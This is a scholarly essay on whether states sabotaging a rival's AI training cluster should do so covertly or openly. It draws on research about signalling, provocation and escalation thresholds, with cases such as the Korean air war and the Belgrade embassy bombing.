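A made-up example shows why this condition matters. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is indifferent to its training cluster, a 30% chance that A is moderately concerned, and a 20% chance that A is determined to stop it. An indifferent A does nothing, and a moderately concerned A will sabotage the cluster but never bomb it. If A is free to bomb, a determined A does so. B can then infer from sabotage that A is only moderately concerned, and the chance that A is determined falls from 20% to zero. If the danger of nuclear war rules out bombing, a determined A has to use sabotage too. B can then infer from sabotage only that A is not indifferent,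 and the chance that A is determined doubles to 40%.

The condition is therefore a reply to the claim that hiding always looks weak, but only a partial reply to O'Rourke, who asks at what point the greater drawbacks of open action make it infeasible. B would have to judge this from outside, and by her account the constraint was absent in most American cases. A crisis between nuclear powers over AI would resemble the Soviet cases more than Guatemala, so sabotage should be stronger evidence of A's resolve than it would be between unequal states.

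However, B learns only that A is likely to go on hacking, and perhaps nothing about whether A would ever go further. If fear of nuclear war kept A from bombing the cluster last month, it will probably keep A from bombing it next month. O'Rourke noticed the same problem in the case studies, which sometimes felt circular to her because a covert intervention seemed mainly to show that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Resolve can mean anything from protecting the status quo in one country to driving a rival out of a whole region, and she asks how a target can tell which of these an operation indicates.

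She also asks how the target knows that anyone is sending it a signal, since states also act covertly to achieve surprise, save money, or break rules they publicly support. Carson and Yarhi-Milo accept that not every covert act is a signal and that these practical motives generally play some part. But B can learn about A's resolve even if A didn't mean to communicate it. If an indifferent government would never have risked sabotaging the cluster, the sabotage is evidence of A's resolve even if A only wanted the chips to fail. A's intentions matter much more when B tries to work out what A wants it to do.

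### Private threats

A can also explain itself privately in words. In standard audience-cost models, private threats are weak. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which the leaders on both sides have domestic audiences. It finds that a private threat, though less believable than a fully credible public one, can be as compelling, because secrecy protects the leader who gives in from their domestic audience. The paper's example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada.

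In the earlier example of tying hands, a public threat led B to believe that A was 70% likely to fight, so refusing was worth −0.33 to B and conceding was worth 0. Now suppose that B's leader faces a domestic penalty of 0.4 for giving in publicly. Conceding is then worth −0.4, so he refuses and risks war. A private threat might raise B's estimate only to 55%, which makes refusing worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (−0.9) = −0.045. If conceding in private carries no penalty, it is still worth 0, so he concedes.

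Archival evidence suggests that leaders take private messages seriously. Katagiri and Min's *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) uses machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare Soviet statements and actions with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced the assessments most, and private statements had more effect than public ones, which were noisier. The study covers only one crisis, as seen from Washington, and the actions were not necessarily covert. Still, it suggests that A could combine hidden damage with a private explanation and lose less credibility than audience-cost theory implies.

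Governments also have reasons other than weak resolve to signal quietly. McManus and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *The logic of "Offstage" Signaling*, studied American support for other countries between 1950 and 2008. They distinguished highly visible "frontstage" signals, such as defence pacts and leaders' visits, from less visible "offstage" ones, such as military aid and arms sales. They expected the United States to support autocracies offstage, because public support would look hypocritical, provoke a backlash at home and sometimes endanger the autocrat.

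The data, which cover 7,187 country-years, mostly fit this argument. One model implies that the odds of receiving only offstage support, rather than none, were about seven times as high for the most autocratic countries as for the most democratic, other things being equal. But the finding depends on how foreign leaders' visits are classified. The *Appendix to “The Logic of ‘Offstage’ Signaling”* reports that these visits attracted slightly fewer *New York Times* articles than large military aid programmes did. When visits were moved out of the frontstage category, the link between autocracy and offstage support shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Arms sales that appear in newspapers are also far less secret than sabotage. The study is mainly useful here as a reply to O'Rourke, because it gives a plausible reason why a committed government would keep quiet.

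### An attack that nobody notices

An alliance can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it, so *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) describes secret alliances as odd from a signalling standpoint. A clandestine attack looks even less promising, since it sends B no message.

Such an attack can still help make B give up. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models an attack that works by making the target underestimate its own chances of success. The paper's motivating example is Stuxnet, which led Iranian officials to doubt their own engineers.

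In the model, A wants B to abandon a project whose true chance of success is *b*. B can't observe *b* and has to rely on a test result, θ. This result equals *b* without an attack and *b* / (1 + γ) with one, where γ is the strength of the distortion. The attack does no physical damage, which isolates the effect of the false information.

The game then has four steps:

1. Chance determines whether A is skilled at such attacks, which makes them cheaper for it. A knows the answer. B knows only that A is unskilled with probability *p*.
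2. A decides whether to attack secretly and whether to threaten sanctions openly.
3. B sees the threat and the test result, and either persists or gives up.
4. If B persists, it suffers sanctions that cost it *S*, and gains *V* if the project succeeds. If B gives up, it gets 0. A benefits whenever the project fails or B abandons it.

In the interesting equilibrium, A threatens sanctions whether or not it is skilled, but attacks only if it is skilled. This requires the benefit of an attack to be greater than its cost to a skilled A and smaller than its cost to an unskilled one. The benefit is that B abandons some projects that would have succeeded, and that A less often has to carry out sanctions that hurt A too.

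Because B knows that its test result may be false, it estimates its chance of success as *p*θ + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ)θ, and gives up if that estimate times *V* is less than *S*.

Suppose sanctions would cost B 0.3 of the project's value, an attack halves the test result, and B thinks A is 80% likely to be unskilled. The project's true chance of success is 40%, so B should continue. After an attack, the test shows 20%. B's estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is below 0.3, so B gives up. Without the attack, the test would have shown 40%, and B would have estimated 48% and continued.

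With the same figures, B's suspicion changes the results. If nobody could carry out such attacks, B would give up whenever its true chance was below 30%.

| How likely B thinks it is that A is skilled | B gives up if its true chance is below, when attacked | B gives up if its true chance is below, when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

The attack works well against an unsuspecting target but achieves almost nothing against a suspicious one. Even so, a skilled A can't just stop, because if B is 90% sure of being sabotaged and A leaves the test alone, B will read an honest result as a distorted one and persist with projects that have only a 16% chance. A therefore keeps spending resources on attacks that barely help. The right-hand column also describes an unskilled A, which always does worse than it would if such attacks were impossible.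 Vićić and colleagues conclude that states should be very careful about persuading rivals that they have capabilities they lack.

The model makes B a little too trusting, because B's belief that it faces a skilled attacker stays the same however bad the test result is, even though a bad result is some evidence of an attack. If all values of *b* are equally likely, making full use of the evidence would raise B's suspicion from 20% to about 33%. B would then give up when the true chance was below 45% instead of 50%, so the effect would be weaker but still present.

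The open threat is essential because, if *S* is zero, B loses nothing by continuing and persists however poor its chances look. Sanctions give B a reason to stop and make clear what A wants, while the hidden attack reduces what B expects to gain by going on. Vićić and colleagues say that any cost B can save by quitting would also give it a reason to stop, and the price of a large training run might be enough. In that case B might give up without learning that anyone had wanted it to.

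Evidence for the model is thin, as expected for attacks that work only if they stay secret. Vićić and colleagues discuss reports that the United States sabotaged North Korean missile tests. Seven of the first eight tests failed. Stuxnet was public knowledge by then, and Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage, honoured his scientists instead of sacking them, and continued the programme. This matches the model's prediction for a suspicious target, but experts disagree about whether the sabotage happened, and North Korea had many other reasons to persist.

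State B might also be hard to discourage if companies elsewhere have trained similar models by similar methods. B's leaders would then already know that the approach works, and repeated failures would make them look for a saboteur. Discouragement is more plausible when B is trying something that nobody has done before.

A also has to choose between discouraging B, which works best if B doesn't know what A can do, and deterring B with a threat, which works only if B does know. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that demonstrating a cyber capability can undermine a threat, because it reveals a weakness that the rival then repairs. In their wargame, which had 1,090 players in 394 sessions, each player chose an action, heard the other players' threats and could then choose a different action. Threats of cyberattack changed players' minds less often than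 nuclear threats did.

### The demand, the limit and the promise to stop

To coerce B, A has to make B connect its losses with something B is doing and believe that the losses will end if B stops. Hidden force is badly suited to both tasks.

The demand is the easier part to convey. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, comes with a demand even if the victim never learns who sent it. Vićić and colleagues also describe a model by Michael Joseph in which unattributed attacks follow the same behaviour so regularly that the target learns to avoid that behaviour. A could try this by sabotaging every training run above a certain size and leaving smaller ones alone. But B would have to suffer several attacks before it saw the pattern, and each one would give its investigators another chance to identify A.

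Limits are harder to convey through hidden force. Carson thinks a covert intervention displays a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint" (*Secret Wars*, quoted in Lawfare). A's secrecy may well convince B that A wants to avoid open war, but B can't infer from it which facilities A will leave alone. Booth and Reddie note that a state which finds an intrusion often can't tell whether its purpose is espionage, preparation for a later attack, a coercive signal or an imminent strike. If B's engineers find A's malware in the cluster's cooling system, they can't know whether it is the whole operation or only the start.

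A promise to stop is the hardest to convey, because A has never admitted that it started. A private promise might still be believable if the leader who makes it faces strong opposition at home. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that such a leader can reassure an enemy in secret, because the enemy could expose the promise and the leader's domestic opponents could then punish him. She tests the argument on Richard Nixon's assurances to China in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the 1993 Oslo Accord.

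A's president could likewise tell B's leaders privately that he was behind the sabotage and will end it if they limit their training runs. If such a deal would infuriate hawks in A, B's leaders could hurt him by exposing it. They may hesitate, since this would also reveal the sabotage and their own concessions to B's citizens. B also can't easily check that A has kept its word. Training runs sometimes fail by accident, so B's leaders would have reason to suspect a new attack after every failure.

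## Why admitted force can provoke the target

Hidden force conveys demands, limits and promises poorly, so a government that chooses it gives up a good deal. In return it hopes for a target that can let the matter drop. This hope depends on three premises:

1. When an attacker publicly admits an attack, the target's leaders pay a price for doing nothing.
2. When the attacker keeps quiet, that price is lower.
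3. Leaders who can do nothing at a low price will often do so.

If all three hold, State A can sabotage State B's cluster, say nothing, and reasonably expect less retaliation than if it had claimed the attack. They also depend on the assumption that an attack can make its victim more willing to fight, which isn't obvious.

### Whether attacks harden their targets

Americans became far more willing to fight Japan after Pearl Harbor. The usual theory of coercion predicts the opposite, because an attack leads the target to expect greater losses if it resists, which should make it readier to give in. Research on American opinion in wartime supports the theory, since support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount and the first few deaths reduce it most. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call an increase in the target's resolve after an attack provocation and test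 whether the effect is real.

Americans' willingness to fight after Pearl Harbor has several possible explanations. The attack may have put American honour and reputation at stake, so that backing down would do them more damage than before. It may have taught Americans something about Japan, such as how far its ambitions went. The deaths may have made people want to win so that the losses would not be wasted, which is sunk cost reasoning. Or American resolve may not have changed, because the public had always been willing to fight for the status quo in Asia and now had to.

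To separate these explanations, Dafoe and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in February 2016 with 1,761 Americans recruited online. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over whether American forces could operate in the East China Sea. Some read nothing more, while others also read about one of four incidents. The table lists three of these incidents, with the share of each group willing to use force to back the American claim.

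| What respondents read | Willing to use force |
|---|---|
| No incident | 40% |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American plane | 46% |
| A Chinese plane makes the same passes and hits the American plane, killing the pilot | 58% |
| China shoots down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |

The most useful comparison is between the near miss and the collision. Both groups read about the same reckless flying, and their views of China's intentions and military strength hardly differed, so they learned nothing new about China from the collision. Support for force was still 12 points higher when the pilot died. In the fourth incident, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm. Respondents who read about it were no more resolved than those who read about no incident, so sunk cost reasoning can't explain the result. Respondents became more resolved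 when a rival's pressure killed someone, caring more about punishing China and honouring the pilot, and less about the risk of war.

The experiment is good evidence that force can provoke, but it does not show that admitted force provokes more, mainly because every respondent knew which country's plane was involved. Respondents also read a short scenario and faced no real consequences for choosing war. After the collision, their tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war rose too little to rule out chance.

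### Where the pressure comes from

Discussions of provocation often treat public anger, concern for reputation abroad, and leaders' own sense of insult as one thing. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish reputation, a calculation about who will challenge a state that gives way, from honour, which is closer to an impulse, though they admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Separating these pressures matters because an attacker's silence reduces some of them more than others.

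Silence does most to prevent public anger, because B's citizens won't demand revenge for a cluster that they think broke down. But people can get angry without a confession. Americans were outraged when their warship *Maine* sank in 1898, although nobody knew whether Spain was responsible or the sinking was an accident. Opinion also seems to have hardened after Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, before there was strong evidence of who did it. If B's citizens can see signs of an attack, A's refusal to comment may do little to calm them.

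Silence protects B's reputation less well. Woodrow Wilson defended a firm response to German attacks by arguing that accepting one violation would bring many more humiliations. B's leaders may fear the same. Silence may keep other countries from learning that B did nothing, but A knows, and A is the state most likely to attack again. Sukin and Hedgecock think the target of a deniable attack may see escalation as the only way to restore deterrence, because doing nothing shows the attacker that it can continue and a response in kind does too little harm to stop it. They cite the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, which followed a series of attacks on American forces by Iranian-backed militias.

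Not admitting an operation does least to reduce the anger of the target's leaders, since they read the intelligence reports. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020), American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin blamed a covert American operation for the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. They thought this was part of the reason he decided to interfere in the 2016 American election, even though Washington had admitted no role in the leak.

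The claim that the attacker's silence makes it easier for the target's leaders to do nothing is therefore strongest when those leaders mainly fear their own public. It is weak when they worry about what the attacker will do next or take the attack personally.

Pressure can also backfire through psychological reactance, which Rosenberg and Siegel (2018), in *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*, describe as a motivation to restore one's freedom after something has threatened or removed it. B's leaders might have been unsure about a costly training run until A forbade it. Unlike wounded honour, reactance needs no audience or insult. If it matters in a crisis, the demand provokes B more than the admission does. A private message saying "we did this, and we will do it again if you rebuild" restricts B's freedom as much as a speech would, while an unexplained breakdown comes with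 no demand. The message A needs to deter B may therefore be what makes B want to resist. However, this research comes mainly from social psychology, clinical psychology and the study of communication, and a government that argues over its decisions for weeks may react differently from a person.

B may also refuse to give in because it doubts A's promises, even if it isn't angry. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a coercer's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. After an admitted strike, B might keep building because it expects A to make further demands whatever B does. The refusal would look the same from outside in either case, but A could soothe anger by helping B's leaders save face, whereas it could reduce B's doubts only by showing restraint.

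Provoking the target can also help the attacker. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, model a crisis in which a challenger's signals make the target more resolved, and find that this can make the signals more credible. Suppose that admitting the strike angers B enough to raise the chance of war by 20 percentage points. A determined A would lose 0.5 in that war and a half-hearted A would lose 2, so the added risk lowers their expected payoffs by 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. If looking determined is worth 0.2 to either type, only the determined A will admit the strike, and B can treat the admission as evidence of resolve. If B never became angry, both types would admit it and B would learn nothing. But the same anger makes B less willing to yield, so B may be sure that A is serious and still fight.

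### Whether leaders use the room

The third premise is about what leaders want. Carson's history of secret interventions gives examples of governments that kept a rival's secret to avoid a wider war, but there are two objections to generalising from them.

Leaders sometimes hold back even when an attack is not secret. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. John F. Kennedy said that they had "fired the first shot", but he resisted commanders who wanted to hit back and offered Nikita Khrushchev a deal. A leader this determined to avoid war may show restraint even if the attacker admits responsibility.

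The other is that leaders who want a fight can create the publicity themselves. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. In 1788 the king of Sweden staged a Russian attack on a Swedish town to win approval for a war. If B's leaders wanted a confrontation over AI, they could publish their evidence against A or fabricate some.

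A's silence therefore matters only if B's leaders would prefer to hold back but would feel they had to retaliate if A admitted the attack. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such leaders are, and A would have to judge before attacking whether B's leaders were among them.

### China as the target

In an American crisis over AI, State B would most likely be China. Its leaders do not face competitive elections, but they care how the public sees them. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke provocations, including old or exaggerated ones, face more public disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. They reject the idea that a foreign provocation simply rallies people behind their government. They tested their argument with Chinese evidence from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, a study that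 uses events outside the researchers' control in place of random assignment.

On this argument, an American admission would not by itself make it hard for Beijing to hold back. Much of the pressure to retaliate would come from the Chinese government's own denunciation, which it could tone down because it controls its press. Still, a president's televised claim to have wrecked a Chinese data centre would be hard to ignore, because foreign governments would wait for a reply and many Chinese citizens would hear about it despite censorship. If Washington stayed silent, Beijing could choose whether its public heard of an attack at all.

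There is less direct evidence on how Chinese citizens would react to an admitted attack than on how Americans would. One of the pilot studies for the East China Sea experiment took place in China and gave similar results. *Tying The Adversary's Hands (2018)*, a doctoral dissertation, uses Chinese sources on the 1962 war with India and the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union to argue that provocation can change the course of real crises. Both cases concern China's leaders, who faced two very different opponents, one of them a nuclear power. But armies fighting over a border can't stay hidden for long, so these cases offer little guidance on how Beijing would respond to an unacknowledged attack.

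The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, complicates any simple view of how admitting force affects the target. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. Washington admitted that its aircraft had dropped them but called the strike a mistake, blaming old maps and a failure to identify the building. Many Chinese did not believe it was a mistake. The authorities let crowds stone the American embassy in Beijing for days, and China suspended military contacts with the United States. The United States apologised and later paid compensation, and the crisis passed without China using force.

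In the East China Sea experiment, a pilot's death in an unplanned collision provoked respondents, but a death in a storm did not. The Belgrade bombing resembles the collision because, even if the Americans chose the wrong building by accident, they were bombing the city on purpose, in a war that China opposed. An attacker's claim that it meant no harm is unlikely to calm people who already object to what it was doing. The American claim may still have given China's leaders a reason to settle, because they could accept an apology without admitting that anyone had coerced them.

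The case shows that an attacker can admit an act without claiming to have intended it. It can't show what silence would have achieved, since nobody could have hidden who was bombing Belgrade. *Coercion and Provocation* lists Belgrade among several crises that costly public apologies helped to calm. An apology would be of little use to State A, though, because it implies that A should not have struck and will try not to do so again, while a deterrent threat requires B to believe that A would. A could apologise for killing a technician, but apologising for hitting the cluster would undermine its threat.

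### Whether deaths provoke more than admission

Dafoe and colleagues reviewed historical cases and concluded that incidents seem to provoke more when they look aggressive, damaging, disrespectful, explicit, public and intentional, when people die, and when nobody apologises. An admission makes an attack more explicit and more public, and usually confirms that it was intentional. The list is only an impression from the cases, and it doesn't show how much each feature matters.

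In their experiment, support for force was 12 points higher after a collision that killed a pilot than after a near miss. It was only another 6 points higher after a deliberate shooting, a difference that could be chance with roughly 350 people in each group. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot in the shooting scenario was also "trespassing", in China's view, and the scenarios differed in other ways. But it suggests that the death mattered more than the intent to kill, and an admission mostly confirms intent.

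Military planners have long understood that a death can commit a country to fight. In 1910, when someone asked the French general Ferdinand Foch how small a British force would be of any practical help, he replied that a single soldier would do, and "we would take good care that he was killed". Foch wanted the soldier's death to give the British public a reason to fight.

In real cases, the effects of secrecy are hard to separate from the effects of bloodshed, because hidden attacks are often cyberattacks that kill nobody, while admitted ones are often air strikes. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis use this as an example of cyber operations relieving pressure, but it is poor evidence that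 secrecy restrained Iran, since the *New York Times* reported the cyberattack the same month. Iran may have held back because nobody died.

If deaths are the main provocation, A's choice of target and method could matter more than whether it admits the attack. An admitted attack that disabled the cluster's power supply without hurting anyone might provoke less than an unadmitted fire that killed engineers. After the fire, B's leaders would face public mourning and a public that wanted someone to blame.

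### The dangers of hiding

Hidden force also creates the moral hazard that Carson described, in which low-risk attacks become frequent. Suppose that each hidden attack on B's cluster has a 2% chance of leading to war and a single admitted attack has a 10% chance. Five hidden attacks together carry a risk of just under 10%, and ten carry about 18%. Hiding is therefore safer than one admitted strike only if A stops after about five attacks. These invented figures assume that the risk stays the same each time. If B became angrier or more suspicious after each attack, the total would rise faster.

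Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations release pressure in quiet periods, because they let leaders act without killing anyone. They accept that, when they wrote in 2020, no state was publicly known to have answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force, which is the optimists' main evidence. But they attribute part of this record to the relative calm between the major powers after 1991, and they expect three things to change it. Rivals competing inside each other's networks could set off a crisis by miscalculation. Governments in a serious crisis would accept risks that they avoid in normal times. And a government that expected a war would be tempted to use its secret access early, before the other side fixed the flaw that allowed it.

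A crisis over a training run could tempt a state to attack before it loses the means to do so. If A had hidden malware in B's cluster and B began checking its systems, A might have only days to use the malware, and so a reason to attack sooner than its diplomacy required.

Surveys suggest that Americans are less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that does the same damage. Optimists find this reassuring, but Healey and Jervis worry that a rival would see a state that won't react strongly to a cyberattack as a tempting target. Their worry is plausible, though it assumes that the rival knows how Americans would react and expects them to keep reacting that way.

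Hidden operations also distort both governments' understanding of who did what. Healey and Jervis think that probably only a few dozen American officials know the full extent of both American operations against a given adversary and that adversary's operations against the United States. Everyone else sees the incoming attacks but not the outgoing ones, so a reprisal looks like an unprovoked assault. The leaders of rival states may know little about what their own hackers are doing. If B retaliated for A's sabotage, most of A's cabinet might not know about the sabotage and could push for a harsh response to what they believed was B's first move.

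Healey and Jervis argue that cyber conflict has been intensifying. They cite the growth of the American cyber force from nobody in 1988 to at least 6,200 people by 2018, and Iran's rush to build its own capability after Stuxnet. The growth in staff shows that governments are doing more, but not that war is closer. Iran's reaction is better evidence because it suggests that a target that does not strike back at once may be preparing to do so later.

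B's leaders would have reason to suspect sabotage after every failed training run, so they might retaliate for an accident. A could truthfully deny responsibility, but B would have little reason to believe A if its leaders had denied real attacks before.

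## Admission as a line that both sides can see

Governments that don't believe each other's denials can still keep a conflict small if both hold back at the same point. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how they might do this without negotiating. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority picked Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. People picked the station because they expected the other person to think of it too, not because it had any special merit as a meeting place.

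He thought rivals find limits in war in much the same way. Each needs a limit that it can expect the other to recognise, so limits tend to form at rivers, borders and differences of kind, and seldom at differences of degree. One of his examples was poison gas. Both armies can follow and check a rule of "no gas", because a single gas shell breaks it, whereas "only a little gas" would leave each guessing how much the other would tolerate, where, and against whom. A line this conspicuous is a salient threshold. It needs no treaty, but once one side crosses it, the fighting may escalate a long way before reaching another obvious limit.

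Kahn built a similar idea into his 44-rung ladder. He divided the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds. These include the first use of nuclear weapons, the first attack on a superpower's homeland and, the highest, the targeting of cities. None of the six concerns whether a state admits what it has done.

Admission still looks like a good candidate for a line that both sides can see. A government has either claimed an attack or it hasn't, and its rival learns of the claim when everyone else does. State A can't admit a strike gradually, the way State B can add chips to its cluster. The weakness is that this line limits only what governments say about an attack, so A could do a great deal of damage without crossing it.

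### Carson's theory of secret war

Carson's *Secret Wars* is the fullest attempt to show that governments treat admission as a line. He argues that secrecy spares leaders the demands of hawks at home and also signals to the rival that the intervener wants the war to stay limited. The signaling effect doesn't depend on public opinion, so it should apply even between two dictatorships.

Carson's idea of a "backstage" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre where people help one another keep up appearances. In *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy (2019) explains that rival governments are the actors, their publics are the audience, and the play is a limited war. Neither government exposes the other, because both would then have to respond to what their publics had seen. Carson calls this collusion, though he mostly means that each side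 keeps quiet without being asked.

Carson tested the theory on 16 interventions in the Spanish Civil War and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. By his own count, it correctly explains both the choice and the reasons for it in 12. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), considers this a strong performance and credits Carson with admitting where the evidence is weak.

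### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson's main case is the air war over Korea. China sent its army into the war in October 1950 but had almost no trained fighter pilots to protect the bridges its troops had to cross. Stalin reluctantly sent Soviet pilots. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, says Moscow disguised them in Chinese uniforms, put Chinese markings on their planes and ordered them to speak Korean over the radio, though they did not keep this up for long in combat.

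Washington suspected early that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea and had good evidence within five months. On 29 March 1951 the US Air Force's listening service reported overhearing pilots and ground controllers speaking excellent Russian, in urgent exchanges that did not sound like training. The CIA (1951) passed this on the next day as the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in combat. Its analysts already expected Moscow to go no further than protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines. A year later the CIA (1952) relayed the Air Force's belief that Soviet officers probably directed the whole enemy air effort from Mukden, in Manchuria.

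According to Schuessler's summary of Carson's figures, between 40,000 and 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles in the Korean War, and the Soviets claimed in their records to have shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. In July 1952 American intelligence analysts concluded in *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* that "a de facto air war exists over North Korea" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union.

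The American government nevertheless kept this from the public. Weathersby says President Truman went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese to avoid a public outcry for war with the Soviet Union. An article on the veterans' website Korean War Educator quotes Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, as saying that if Washington disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation". The article gives no source for the quotation, but Nitze's reported words agree with Weathersby's account and match the domestic half of Carson's theory almost exactly.

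Both governments also restrained their pilots. Stalin kept Soviet pilots away from territory held by UN forces so that the enemy could not capture one and put him on display. Some of the dead were buried at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, and the Soviet public learned only that they had died on a special mission. American rules allowed pilots to chase enemy planes into Manchuria only under tight restrictions. According to the same article, many pilots ignored the restrictions, and an informal code developed of not asking or telling about it.

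Korea is good evidence that officials thought an admission would be dangerous, but weaker evidence that silence kept the war limited, because the fighting was also limited geographically. American analysts in 1952 thought Moscow could send still more aircraft "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a wider war, but that the Kremlin would see a grave risk of global war in sending Soviet-manned planes over UN-held territory. The limit they singled out was therefore geographical. Stalin's order linked the two limits by using the geographical one to protect the secret. If a Soviet pilot had strayed south and crashed, nobody could have told afterwards whether the intrusion or the exposure had caused the crisis.

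Truman might also have shown restraint regardless of what the public knew, because he did not want a third world war. According to the Korean War Educator article, an American reporter confirmed the Soviet pilots' presence in 1951 and an American general admitted it. Yet both governments went on denying it, and the war did not spread. That suggests an official denial can still work after the news gets out, though the evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how many Americans had read the report and believed it.

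Schuessler's main objection is that secret wars happen where the great powers can tolerate losing. He doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Carson replies that leaders who all want to avoid a huge war can still stumble into one through unintended retaliation, so they look for ways to keep control. His reply explains why secrecy is useful but not why a government would accept defeat to preserve it. If A's leaders believed that B's training run would settle the balance of power for good, their position would be closer to the Taiwan case than to Korea. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, adds that a hidden operation has to be fairly small. In late 1950 no small force could have rescued North Korea, so China had to intervene massively. A would face a similar choice if quiet sabotage failed to stop B.

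### Three other lines in the same place

Hidden and admitted attacks usually also differ in means and deaths, and may differ in place, since an attack can hit the rival's own territory or a third country. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) report that studies using observational data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. They mention the "bloodless, secret nature" of such attacks as a possible reason, which combines secrecy, means and deaths. The examples below separate these differences.

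| Attack | Admitted? | Means | Deaths | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corrupts B's training run and announces it on television | Yes | Cyber | None | B's territory |
| A bombs B's cluster at night, kills 60 people and denies it | No | Physical | Many | B's territory |
| A bombs an empty data centre that B is building abroad and admits it | Yes | Physical | None | Third country |
| A secretly disables the cluster's cooling, and the fire kills two technicians | No | Cyber | Few | B's territory |
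| Soviet pilots fight American ones over North Korea | No | Physical | Many | Third country |

The East China Sea experiment suggests that admission is not the most important of the four lines. If it were, B's leaders would find the first attack worse than the second. They probably would not, since a pilot's death seemed to matter more in the experiment than the intent behind it.

How much an admission matters probably depends on the other three lines. Staying silent conceals less after a bombing than after a corrupted training run, because B's citizens can see the crater. Moscow's part in the air war over Korea stayed secret for nearly three years while its pilots were dying, but they died in a war zone, where people expected pilots to be killed and Moscow could invent a vague explanation. B would have no such explanation for a burnt-out data centre near one of its own cities in peacetime.

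*Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2023) has the most direct evidence on how experts rank attacks. Lin-Greenberg surveyed foreign policy experts from more than one country and used their answers to build an escalation ladder that includes newer means such as drones and cyberattacks. The more physically present and visible an action was, the higher the experts placed it.

This supports a line between cyber and physical attacks better than one between denied and admitted attacks. A bomber is physically present whether or not its government admits the attack. Admitting a cyberattack on television makes it visible but doesn't make the malware any more physically present. Lin-Greenberg's ranking therefore fits Carson's theory only so far as admission makes an attack easier to see. The ranking also comes from experts judging hypothetical actions, not from governments under attack. Other researchers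 have used survey experiments to test whether cyber means act as a firebreak, a gap that keeps retaliation from spreading.

If MAIM is to tolerate covert sabotage but count overt sabotage as a further step, both governments must see the same line. If the line they see in practice runs between hacking and bombing, A could cross it with an unacknowledged air strike while believing it had not.

### Where the line fails

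An admission seems to add little when everybody already knows who did it. Reiter argues that secrecy is a matter of degree, with Germany's real efforts to hide its part in the Spanish Civil War in the middle of the scale and China's "volunteers" in Korea at the open end. American analysts estimated that 680,000 Chinese troops were in Korea by July 1952, and calling them volunteers hid nothing. Carson answers that what counts is whether a government acknowledges the intervention, which fixes the line at the official statement.

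An admission may matter even when everyone already knows who was responsible. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't serve as evidence of state practice, which is one of the sources of customary international law. Schuessler points to Carson's idea that a government that keeps denying the obvious shows it is still committed to a limited war. An admission would withdraw that assurance. But a state can also deny an act in public while hinting at it in private. If A's officials told friendly journalists off the record that A had wrecked the cluster, B's leaders could reasonably disagree about whether A had admitted it.

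B may also draw the line elsewhere, or not recognise it at all. Carson believes that leaders learned over the twentieth century how to use secrecy to limit wars, but Winter-Levy thinks he may be too optimistic. Even if Carson is right about the Cold War, the lesson may not carry over to AI. Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets were more willing to escalate after deniable attacks, so they evidently did not all see denial as restraint. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder*, which tries to repair the ladder model, concedes that ladders often fit different countries badly.

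Governments have reasons to leave such lines vague. Mishra, in *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence*, notes that the 2022 US National Defense Strategy attributed a high risk of inadvertent escalation in cyberspace to unclear norms and thresholds but recommended no fix. States, including the United States, have used the ambiguity to keep many options for retaliation. So A may not want B to know exactly where the line is.

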